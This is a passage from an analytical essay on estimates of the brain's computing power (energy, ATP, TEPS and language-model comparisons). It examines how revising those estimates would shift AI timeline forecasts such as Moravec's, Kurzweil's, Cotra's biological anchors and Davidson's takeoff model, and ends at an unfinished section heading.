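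A similar calculation, which does not use Landauer's limit, counts molecules of ATP, the brain's fuel. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful work as one FLOP, which would put the maximum at about 2e19 FLOP/s. To reach the equivalent of 2e21 FLOP/s, each molecule would have to do the work of ten FLOP.

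*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* seems to contradict all this by claiming that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy for its computing and communication. The calculation appears in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025). It starts from 6.24e18 operations per second, which is a theoretical maximum and not a measured rate, and assumes that each operation erases 128 bits. This gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, while the brain is thought to spend about 3 watts on computing and communication. With 1e15 operations per second, the same method would put the brain at about 8,000 times the minimum.

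With a simple model in which each neuron loses about one bit per spike, Sandberg gets a very different answer. In this model, the brain uses about 100 billion times the minimum energy. As he says, assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want."

### Traffic between neurons

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, proposed comparing brains and computers by how fast they move information around. The unit is TEPS, or traversed edges per second. To measure it, a supercomputer searches a huge random network and counts how many links it follows each second. A brain can't run this test, but its synapses are links between neurons, and a spike arriving at a synapse is roughly equivalent to following one link. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives this calculation:

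1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* then converts the result to FLOP/s using data from eight supercomputers, which performed roughly 500 FLOP for every link they followed. If the same ratio holds for brains, which AI Impacts had not investigated, the total is about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

This check is only partly independent of the mechanistic estimates, because it starts with the same count of spikes arriving at synapses. It assigns each spike about 500 FLOP, whereas Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The 500 comes from how engineers balanced processors and wiring in one generation of supercomputers, and that balance has changed. At the growth rates Zanichelli and colleagues give, processing speed would have outpaced memory and chip-to-chip bandwidth by a factor of 40 to 100 since the 2014 rankings that AI Impacts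 used. If supercomputers' TEPS grew only as fast as bandwidth, the same method would now give a much higher figure for the same brain.

Christiano compared the brain with a single V100 chip and got a much lower figure. He estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. The V100 moves 1e12 to and from its memory and 3e11 to other chips. Since the chip moves more data in both cases, one might guess that its 1e14 FLOP/s also at least matches the brain's computation. But its memory is thousands of times smaller than the brain's, so a comparison based on memory would favor the brain.

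Communication is more useful as a check on the highest estimates. At 2e21 FLOP/s, the brain would do the equivalent of at least 3 million FLOP for every spike it delivers. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two numbers from memory in a modern chip can take about as much energy as 64,000 additions. A chip that did 3 million additions per fetch would spend only about 2% of its energy on fetching. AI Impacts estimates that the brain spends at least 10% of its energy on communication, and perhaps much more. If the brain used so little energy per FLOP, evolution could probably have improved it by shifting resources from computation to communication.

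### Language models

For each token of text a language model produces, it uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition:

FLOP/s = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post about the chips of a few years ago, puts the practical speed for a single piece of text at about 50 tokens per second. Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, so the formula has to be applied to a range of sizes. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. At 50 tokens per second, it needs about 4e12 FLOP/s. A model that used 1 trillion parameters per token would need 1e14 FLOP/s, and one that used 10 trillion would need 1e15. Long texts require more computation because the model also has to compare each new token with earlier ones.

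A single piece of text therefore probably takes less computation than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. According to the post, one H100 chip performs about 1e15 FLOP/s and draws 700 watts, 35 times as much power as a brain. The chip can work on many texts at once.

For the tasks a model does as well as a person, this is better evidence than the retina or Drexler's networks, because it does not require guessing what share of the brain is involved. If a model can solve a hard software problem within an hour at 1e14 FLOP/s, 1e14 is enough for that task, however much computation a neuron does. This makes it hard to argue that writing or programming requires 1e21 FLOP/s, but it does not lower estimates for copying a brain.

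The formula covers only one copy of a model. A system that runs a thousand copies in parallel needs a thousand times as many FLOP/s, so 1e14 per copy would become 1e17. A single copy may also write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, which takes more time and more total computation, but not more FLOP/s.

A typical model also keeps its parameters fixed while it works, unlike a person, whose synapses change during months in a new job. The model can still use notes and earlier text. Updating its parameters continually would require more arithmetic, and how much more depends on the learning rule.

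A model may know more languages than any person and still fail at something most people find easy, so its FLOP/s are an upper bound only for the tasks it can do. Text tasks leave out most of what controlling a body requires, such as processing signals from a million fibers in each eye and adjusting muscles in time to catch a falling cup. The cerebellum, which is important for movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith cites reports that some of the few people born without one have nearly normal intelligence, though others are severely impaired and problems with movement are common. We may therefore learn little about the computation that most of the brain's neurons do from a model that matches a person's writing.

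## How forecasts use the brain estimate, and how far a revision moves them

Early forecasters used the brain estimate directly and expected human-level AI roughly when people could buy a computer as fast as a brain. Later forecasters used it to work out the total computation needed to train a model with human abilities, and asked when a developer could afford that much. In the simplest version of either forecast, affordable computing power grows by a steady percentage each year. The change in the forecast date therefore depends on the logarithm of the error in the brain estimate, so even a very large error moves the date by a limited number of years.

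### Waiting for the hardware

In 1998, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought over the twentieth century, extended the curve, and concluded that cheap machines would reach his brain estimate of 1e14 instructions per second in the 2020s. Kurzweil used the same method in 1999 with a brain estimate of 2e16 calculations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match a brain by about 2020. He put human-level AI later, at 2029, because both men thought it would take more than hardware. Moravec expected software to improve along with the machines, while Kurzweil expected researchers to learn the brain's methods from detailed scans.

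The calculation behind such a date is:

years until parity = log(speed needed ÷ speed affordable now) ÷ log(g)

Here g is the factor by which affordable speed grows each year. If new findings multiply the brain estimate by R, the date moves by:

shift in years = log(R) ÷ log(g)

If affordable speed doubles every 18 months, g is 1.59. Raising the brain estimate tenfold then delays the forecast date by 5 years, and raising it a millionfold delays it by 30. Glia seem likely to double the estimate at most, or thereabouts, which would add 18 months. The brain estimate matters more when hardware improves more slowly. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the tenfold increase adds about 8 years and the millionfold increase about 50.

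The formula also works for revisions that lower the estimate. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 spikes per second with Lennie's 0.16 divides his total by 1,250, which moves parity about 15 years earlier, from 2020 to around 2005. The $1,000 computers of 2005 could do very little that a person can, so using the more accurate firing rate would have made his forecast worse.

### From running a model to training one

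Hardware parity leaves out the computation needed to produce the program. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The report estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI) model, meaning one whose effects would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Her biological anchors are quantities from biology from which she guessed the training compute, the total FLOP used to produce the model.

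She gave most weight to three anchors that use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words of text in that time. H is the effective horizon, the subjective time that must pass before the model gets one useful piece of feedback. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback the model needs. Cotra's central value for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much feedback.

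The brain estimate is used to set F. She started from 1e15 FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, to 1e16, because the neural networks of 2020 might use computation less efficiently than brains do. To get P, she reasoned that typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing F by that figure gives about 3e14 parameters, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses in a brain.

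The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customers' calls might learn mostly from feedback on its next few words. But she thought a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and evolution may have needed whole generations to select good learners over bad ones. If training works the same way, one piece of feedback could take months or years of subjective time. She therefore considered short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

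The long-horizon calculation starts by raising 3e14 to the power 0.8, which gives 3.8e11. With K at 1,700, the value Cotra used in an example, the model needs about 6.5e14 pieces of feedback. Each takes 3.2e7 subjective seconds at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so the total is about 2e38 FLOP, compared with her median of 1e38. The same calculation for the short horizon gives 2e32 FLOP, twenty times her median of 1e31, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of single values.

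### The other anchors and their weights

The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets the number of parameters to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build brains, rather than all possible brains, and that researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything that compact. She found the genome more plausible as a guide to how much of the training needs a long horizon.

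The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. At 1e15 FLOP/s over 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, this is 1e24 FLOP. She multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because the models of the time needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years.

For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. She assumed that 1e21 animals were alive at any time and that a typical one computed about as much as a nematode worm, or 1e4 FLOP/s. Over 1e16 seconds, that comes to 1e41 FLOP.

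| Anchor | Weight | Training FLOP | Median | Effect of a tenfold higher brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Brain FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds × 1,000 | 1e27, later 1e28 | 10 times |
| Short horizon | 20% | F × H × K × P^0.8, H about 32 seconds | 1e31 | About 60 times |
| Genome | 10% | F × H × K × (7.5e8)^0.8, H about 5 years | 3e33 | 10 times |
| Medium horizon | 30% | F × H × K × P^0.8, H about 9 hours | 3e34 | About 60 times |
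| Long horizon | 15% | F × H × K × P^0.8, H about 1 year | 1e38 | About 60 times |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s | 1e41 | None directly |
| None of these is enough | 10% | Not estimated | None | None |

Anchors with 80% of the weight therefore depend on the brain estimate. The three horizon anchors, which carry 65%, change more than proportionally because the estimate affects them twice. A tenfold increase in F means that each subjective second of training takes ten times as much computation. It also implies ten times as many parameters, which need 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as much feedback. Total training computation therefore rises by a factor of 63, which Cotra rounds to about two orders of magnitude.

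The lifetime median has two values because she later adjusted it. She reasoned that if a transformative model took no more computation to train than AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, some company would have trained one already. She therefore ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 1e27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and raised its median to 1e28 FLOP.

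Combining this distribution with forecasts of computer prices, spending and algorithms gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors*. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives slightly later dates for the 10% and 50% chances, 2036 and 2055. He estimated that training a model ten times the size of a brain on long tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices. He adds that technical reviewers disputed the treatment of task length more than any other part of the analysis.

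### Automating the research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model derived the training requirement in the same way but modeled progress toward it differently. According to the forecasting group AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and modeled how AI would take over more of them as it improved. In the model, this automation adds to human researchers' work and speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns, because each software improvement takes more research than the last.

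Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a developer doubles its chips and halves the computation its algorithm needs, its effective compute quadruples. His central assumption was that training AI that can do every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them. Accounting for the automation of research moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

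This acceleration does little to shrink the effect of a higher brain estimate, even though the last few orders of magnitude go by quickly. Raising the final requirement tenfold also raises the level at which AI can do 20% of the tasks, provided the distance between the two stays the same. The acceleration then starts later, and the extra tenfold has to come from the slower growth beforehand. The formula should therefore use the growth rate from before AI does much of the research.

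### Converting a revision into years

For the lifetime anchor, if the brain needs 1e21 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, then 1e9 seconds of life take 1e30 FLOP instead of 1e24. Cotra's optimistic price for 2020 was 1e17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, 1e24 FLOP cost $10 million and 1e30 cost $10 trillion, before she multiplied by 1,000.

The delay caused by a millionfold difference in price depends on how fast effective compute grows. According to Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but Epoch AI, a research group, later measured a factor of 10.7. The table uses both rates. The columns for proportional anchors apply to the lifetime and genome anchors, and those for horizon anchors include the second effect, through the number of parameters.

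| Increase in brain estimate | Hardware parity, 18-month doubling | Proportional anchors, 3.6 times a year | Proportional anchors, 10.7 times a year | Horizon anchors, 3.6 times a year | Horizon anchors, 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 years | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 5 years | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 times | 15 years | 5.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 years | 10.8 | 5.8 | 19 | 10.5 |

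If accounting for glia doubled the brain estimate, it would delay the lifetime anchor by six and a half months at the expected growth rate and three and a half months at the measured one. It would delay the horizon anchors by about a year at the expected rate and about six months at the measured one. A mechanism that added 1e14 FLOP/s to an estimate of 1e15 would delay the lifetime anchor by less than a month at either rate.

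The horizon columns probably overstate the effect of dendrites. Cotra ties the number of parameters, P, to F, so more arithmetic per neuron also means more parameters to learn in her formula. But the extra arithmetic in dendrites mostly reproduces the physics of the cell, which experience does not change. A forecaster who raises the estimate because of dendrites should therefore raise F but not P, which gives the shift in the proportional columns. At the expected growth rate, the top of the range that the evidence on dendrites supports, about 1e18 FLOP/s, would then delay the forecast by 5.4 years instead of 9.7.

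Findings about learning could have the opposite effect. If a brain learns by adjusting ion channels or molecules as well as synapses, it may have more parameters than anyone has counted, even if changing them takes little arithmetic. Ten times as many parameters with the same F would multiply the training compute by 6.3 and delay the horizon anchors by about 17 months, at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year. This assumes that a model needs as many parameters as the brain has adjustable parts, which Cotra did not assume. She estimated P from the ratios found in artificial networks and used synapses only for comparison.

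### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes a constant rate of growth. Kurzweil expected the growth of computing to accelerate, so a higher brain estimate would delay his forecast by less than the formula implies. Cotra expected growth to slow, which makes the delay longer. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run rises quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years. Computer prices halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. Together, these rates give growth of roughly 2.5 times a year after 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the forecast by 2.5 years for the lifetime anchor and 4.5 years for the horizon anchors. She also caps the total gain from algorithms at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, so growth slows further once the cap is reached.

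A slowdown could come sooner. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, estimated that spending could keep rising only until around 2030, when a leading company's computing equipment would cost close to a trillion dollars. If spending then stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, the only gains would come from cheaper hardware. With a dollar buying 40% more computation each year, a tenfold increase in the brain estimate would delay the forecast by almost seven years. The brain estimate therefore matters most if AI still lacks the required computation when spending stops growing.

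Other forecasters expect a smaller change. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compares events with a scenario the project's members had published. If progress continued at the pace observed in 2025, the scenario's period of rapid takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers would delay it by a year or less, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

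The evolution anchor limits the effect of an upward revision. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that the anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough. She pointed out that training AlphaStar had used less computation than one second of evolution by her count. She also argued that natural selection is wasteful, because populations are larger than a search needs and survival depends partly on luck. If the brain estimate rose a millionfold, her formula would put the medium horizon above 1e45 FLOP. But anyone who still accepted her 90% figure would have to shift most of the probability to the evolution anchor, so the median could rise only from about 3e34 to about 1e41 FLOP. If computation grew 3.6 times a year, that rise would take 12 years, instead of the 19 needed to reach 1e45.

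This limit holds only if the discovery doesn't apply to worms. A discovery about every synapse in every animal would raise the evolution anchor too. Another version of the anchor depends even more closely on the human brain. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt start from the energy that Earth has received from the Sun and convert it into FLOP at the FLOP per joule of a human brain or body. This gives upper bounds of 6e40 and 2e40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's 1e41. But the conversion rate is a brain estimate divided by power use, so if the brain does ten times as many FLOP/s on the same 20 watts, both bounds rise tenfold.

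Wide uncertainty about the training requirement also weakens the effect of a revision. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's distribution for this requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. If the 90% probability assigned to the anchors were spread evenly over 20 orders, each would hold 4.5 percentage points. A tenfold rise in the brain estimate moves the horizon anchors by 1.8 orders, so it would lower the chance of having enough compute by a given year by about eight percentage points. A doubling would lower it by two or three. The actual distribution is denser in the middle, so the effect there is somewhat larger.

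The brain estimate was also a distribution, and Carlsmith had already given some probability to very high figures. Evidence for 1e18 would make some values in that distribution more likely and others less, without raising the whole distribution by a factor of 1,000. The date would therefore shift by less than the table shows.

Lowering the brain estimate brings the forecast forward by less than the formula implies. It moves more of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors into the range of computation that Cotra had ruled out because companies could already afford it. This also makes those anchors less credible.

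### The inputs that moved the forecast

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks late, and the brain estimate contributed little to the error. Alexander traces most of it to algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figures imply that their efficiency tripled each year. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not measure and optimize its efficiency directly. But later work found that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster at the frontier, where more remains to be improved.

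Alexander says the forecasters expected effective compute to grow by 3.6 times a year. Physical compute alone coincidentally grew at that rate, and the threefold gain from algorithms brought the measured growth in effective compute to about 10.7 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the difference between the expected and measured rates. The rest came mostly from longer training runs, which the forecasters had left out.

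This error shifts the forecast by about ten years. Alexander describes the forecast as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes almost 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year and less than 12 at 10.7 times. To gain the same ten years at the slower rate, neuroscientists would have had to lower the brain estimate about a thousandfold, if the horizon anchors are right. Yet by her own account, Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement, and of the model's four main parts she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

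Alexander also found that the forecast barely changes if one removes every anchor except the most plausible, the medium-horizon anchor, which assumes a model the size of a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. Anchors with lower medians hold 35% of the probability and those with higher medians hold 25%, with another 10% for the case where none is enough. The middle of the distribution therefore already falls within the medium-horizon anchor.

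This shows that the result does not depend much on including worms or genomes. It does not test the brain estimate, because the remaining anchor is among the most sensitive to that estimate. The horizon still matters, because the short and medium medians are 3.5 orders of magnitude apart. Covering that gap takes more than six years at growth of 3.6 times a year, and more than three at 10.7. A forecaster who moved all the weight to one end of the range would get a noticeably different date.

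In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, so called for their record on other questions, predicted other inputs to Cotra's model: computer prices, spending on training runs and progress in algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their answers into the model and got about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with more than 50% from Cotra's own inputs. The study found that how fast prices fall and how fast spending doubles could both significantly change the forecast date. When asked about 2070 directly, the superforecasters gave only 3.75%, so most of them evidently did not believe the model even with their own numbers in it.

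### Recalculating Davidson's model

Crox's update provides a more detailed comparison because he changed two inputs separately. Davidson's interactive model originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040, and Epoch AI's growth rates moved that to late 2034. Crox says the growth rate rose from about 2.5 times a year to about 12, a wider gap than in Alexander's figures, though he made cautious assumptions when he entered the new rates.

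His second change was to base the training requirement on what AI could already do instead of on biology. He estimated that the systems of late 2024, which he put at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, and Crox used that assumption to calculate the requirement for full automation. It fell from 1e36 effective FLOP to 2e32. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown and for faster and slower scenarios, he gave an average date of 2030.

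Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers. Crox says those numbers account for five or six years of the change, and that lowering the compute requirement moved the date more when he applied each change by itself. So such a forecast still depends heavily on how much compute AI needs. But Crox lowered that requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude without using any finding about the brain, and his 2.5% estimate is a judgment that he admits is hard to support with data.

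His result also provides a check on the formula. By the formula, a reduction of 3.7 orders of magnitude should bring the date forward by about nine years if growth is 2.5 times a year, and by between six and seven years if it is 3.6 times a year. In the full model, the date came forward by eight years, which is between the two. A change in the brain estimate alone would produce the same reduction if the estimate fell about 5,000-fold under a proportional anchor, or about 100-fold under a horizon anchor.

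### Growth in 2026

The rate of 10.7 times a year comes from data for 2020 to 2025, and there are signs that progress has sped up since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of what models can do and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The measures track abilities rather than effective compute, so they can't be used directly in the formula. Some of the improvement comes from computation that models do while answering, which a forecast based on training compute leaves out.

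If effective compute also grows faster than the measured rate, the brain estimate will matter even less. If it grew a hundredfold a year instead of 10.7 times, a tenfold revision would delay a proportional anchor by six months, and a millionfold revision would delay it by three years. The same revisions would delay the horizon anchors by about 11 months and five and a half years.

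## Whether the brain estimate was ever the binding constraint

A brain estimate could determine the date in a forecast even if developers don't have to reach the brain's computing power before AI matches people. Cotra's model estimates when someone could afford a given amount of training, so anything that raises that amount delays the forecast date, even if researchers are actually waiting for better data or a better idea. Karnofsky, who was helping to run Open Philanthropy at the time, acknowledged that the model treats computing power as the only major obstacle and that there are probably others.

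A constraint is binding if easing it, with everything else unchanged, would make the outcome happen sooner. Cheaper chips might do that, but a finding about dendrites can't, because it leaves the chips, data and programs as they were. At most, it shows that developers have further to go than they thought, and only if the brain's computation determines that distance.

### From complicated neurons to later AI

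Anyone who treats a discovery about neurons as a reason to expect AI later is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Neurons do more than simple models assume.
2. A computer needs many more operations to reproduce what they do.
3. AI has to perform that many operations to match people.
4. Computing power is what AI is waiting for, so AI will match people only when developers can afford that many operations.

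Research on dendrites, astrocytes and learning supports the claim that neurons and neighboring cells do more than simple models assume. It gives weaker support to the claim that the brain performs many more operations as a result. The evidence on dendrites is consistent with anything from almost no added computation to about 1e18 FLOP/s, and most of the slow signals add little.

If the brain performs 1e18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate, Cotra's forecast would be delayed by several years, provided that AI has to match the brain's operations and computing power is what developers lack. The operations inside a neuron are irrelevant if a program can match people with less computation, however scarce chips are. And developers who already have enough computing power but lack something else could meet a somewhat higher requirement without delay.

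### Whether AI needs what neurons do

The best reason to think AI must reproduce what neurons do is that people learn from so little experience. GPT-3 needed thousands of years' worth of reading, and people become fluent with a tiny fraction of that. Perhaps they learn quickly because their dendrites hold separate voltages, or because each synapse has many internal variables. If so, an AI system made of simpler units might never learn as efficiently.

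Evolution also tends to select against waste, so the energy that active dendrites use presumably benefits the animal. In the experiments with ELM networks, moderately complex units performed best for a fixed number of FLOP.

None of this shows that AI needs as many operations as a simulation of neurons. Dendrites may be how cells carry out a good learning rule, and a programmer who knew the rule might need only a few operations per synapse. Developers can also make up for slow learning with more training, because they have to train a model only once. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected large computers at the factory to do the learning for robots, which would then start work fully educated. Efficient learning matters more to an animal, which has to learn everything for itself, than to a company that can copy a trained model.

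### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks brain estimates are useless for forecasting AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. His main objection is that brains and computers use computation in different ways, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to the amount AI will need.

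He compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that this is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks a prediction based on matching the brain's operations would look just as absurd if we knew how brains and future AI systems use them.

Yudkowsky also expects that a well-designed AI could work with fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognizes at a glance can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. A chip can do billions of sequential steps a second. One fast processor can simulate a thousand slow ones running in parallel, but the reverse isn't generally possible. Some tasks that occupy a huge number of neurons may therefore take few operations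 on a chip. Precision gives chips a similar advantage, since exact arithmetic is hard with noisy synapses.

He also claims that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy its computation requires. This is weaker evidence, because published figures for that ratio differ by many orders of magnitude. A brain could also waste energy pumping ions and still run an excellent program.

Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses, would turn out to depend on fast, computationally intensive processes inside the cell. But he found it unbelievable that the brain might already use computation as efficiently as any intelligent system could. He could therefore accept that neurons do far more than Moravec assumed without expecting AI any later.

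Karnofsky replied that Cotra's anchors are more useful as a rough upper limit than as a way to pinpoint a date. He argued that by the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, someone will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. On the comparison with energy, he said he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and were now approaching the brain's. He thought computation fitted that pattern reasonably well.

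In the discussion that followed, Adam Shimi described evolution and AI research as two paths through a space of possible designs. He read Yudkowsky as saying that anyone who uses the length of one path to predict the length of the other has to show that the paths are connected. Another participant answered that they are, because AI researchers partly copy the brain.

Karnofsky's defense preserves a use for the anchors, but it doesn't support the argument for later AI. If a discovery about neurons raises the upper limit, AI may still arrive just as early. The discovery would imply a delay only if the brain's computation were close to the minimum a task requires, as Christiano expected for some tasks. The brain's computation is evidently well above the minimum for much of the work people do with text and code, since one copy of a language model probably runs on less than 1e15 FLOP/s.

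### Computing power as the pacing factor

The claim that AI has been waiting for computing power has better support. Moravec pointed out that computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), because research groups had moved from the largest machines to cheaper ones and more groups shared the money. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

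AI programs seemed to become more capable as computers became faster. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared at about 100 MIPS. Chess programs had run on far larger machines all along because computer companies wanted the publicity. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, analyzed positions as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would have.

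The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether these examples were representative. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, observed that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected those fields to need a lot of computing power. They had instead chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and progress on those problems need not follow the speed of computers. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would support firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

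Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS and double in power every year, so they reach his brain estimate of 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the money instead went to ten researchers with $10 million machines, the hardware would be ready in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

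Accepting this reply means accepting that AI also depends on how fast people make discoveries. Hanson pointed out that if extra researchers were always equally productive, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people. The plan sounds foolish because discoveries build on one another and take time.

Moravec still held that, under the conditions of 1998, "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". He allowed that other obstacles would matter more if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, which was his own estimate for the brain. So even he did not expect hardware as fast as a brain to be enough if it arrived before the research was done.

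The record since 2012, when neural networks trained on graphics chips began to win image-recognition contests, supports him better than his own examples did. Larger training runs have repeatedly produced better models, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the improvement since 2020 to the construction of giant data centers. But at the rates Epoch AI measured, better algorithms supplied almost half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

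More computing power or better ideas would therefore probably have brought better AI sooner, so both were binding constraints in the sense used here. But we can't infer from this how much computing power AI needs in total, or whether that amount has anything to do with the brain.

### What happened when hardware caught up

Moravec's 1988 forecast is a test of the idea that AI arrives when hardware matches the brain. He estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to follow, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to Yudkowsky, but human-level AI did not follow.

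By 2009 Moravec expected to need another 20 or 30 years, partly because he thought computer prices were falling more slowly than before. Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for this slowdown and found recent prices in line with his earlier projections.

Hardware also passed Carlsmith's higher estimate without producing human-level AI. In 2020, $100,000 worth of V100 chips nominally supplied 1e15 FLOP/s, and the supercomputer Fugaku supplied far more. GPT-3, the leading language model that year, could not do most desk work.

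Later models show that the hardware of 2020 could have run much better AI than existed at the time. This holds even if the brain needs 1e18 FLOP/s, as in the higher estimates, which would make even Fugaku too slow and explain why there was no human-level AI in 2020. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, can write programs and solve mathematical problems that were far beyond GPT-3. Its parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so about 21 V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory apiece could have stored them. Those chips would have cost around $210,000 in 2020 and supplied 2e15 FLOP/s, about 500 times what one copy of the model needs.

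The computation to train it might have been affordable too. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token:

6 × 3.7e10 parameters × 1.48e13 tokens ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

At Cotra's optimistic price for 2020, 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this would have cost about $33 million. A large technology company could have paid that for a model years ahead of its time if its researchers had known how to design it and prepare the data. In 2020 they mainly lacked knowledge, though they acquired some of it through experiments on larger machines.

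This calculation shows that AI could improve a great deal without more FLOP/s to run each copy, which is the quantity that a brain estimate measures. DeepSeek-V3 falls well short of human-level AI, however, so the calculation leaves open whether human-level AI could have run on 21 chips.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, goes further and argues that AI still lacks the brain's algorithm and that FLOP/s are not the main obstacle. If he is right, a discovery about neurons could have the opposite effect from the one the four premises predict. If neuroscientists found that dendrites carry out a powerful learning rule, the estimate of the computation inside a neuron might rise, but AI researchers would also know how to build a better learner, so AI could arrive sooner. This remains speculative, because nobody has identified such a rule and companies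 have made rapid progress without one.

### Arguments about the other inputs

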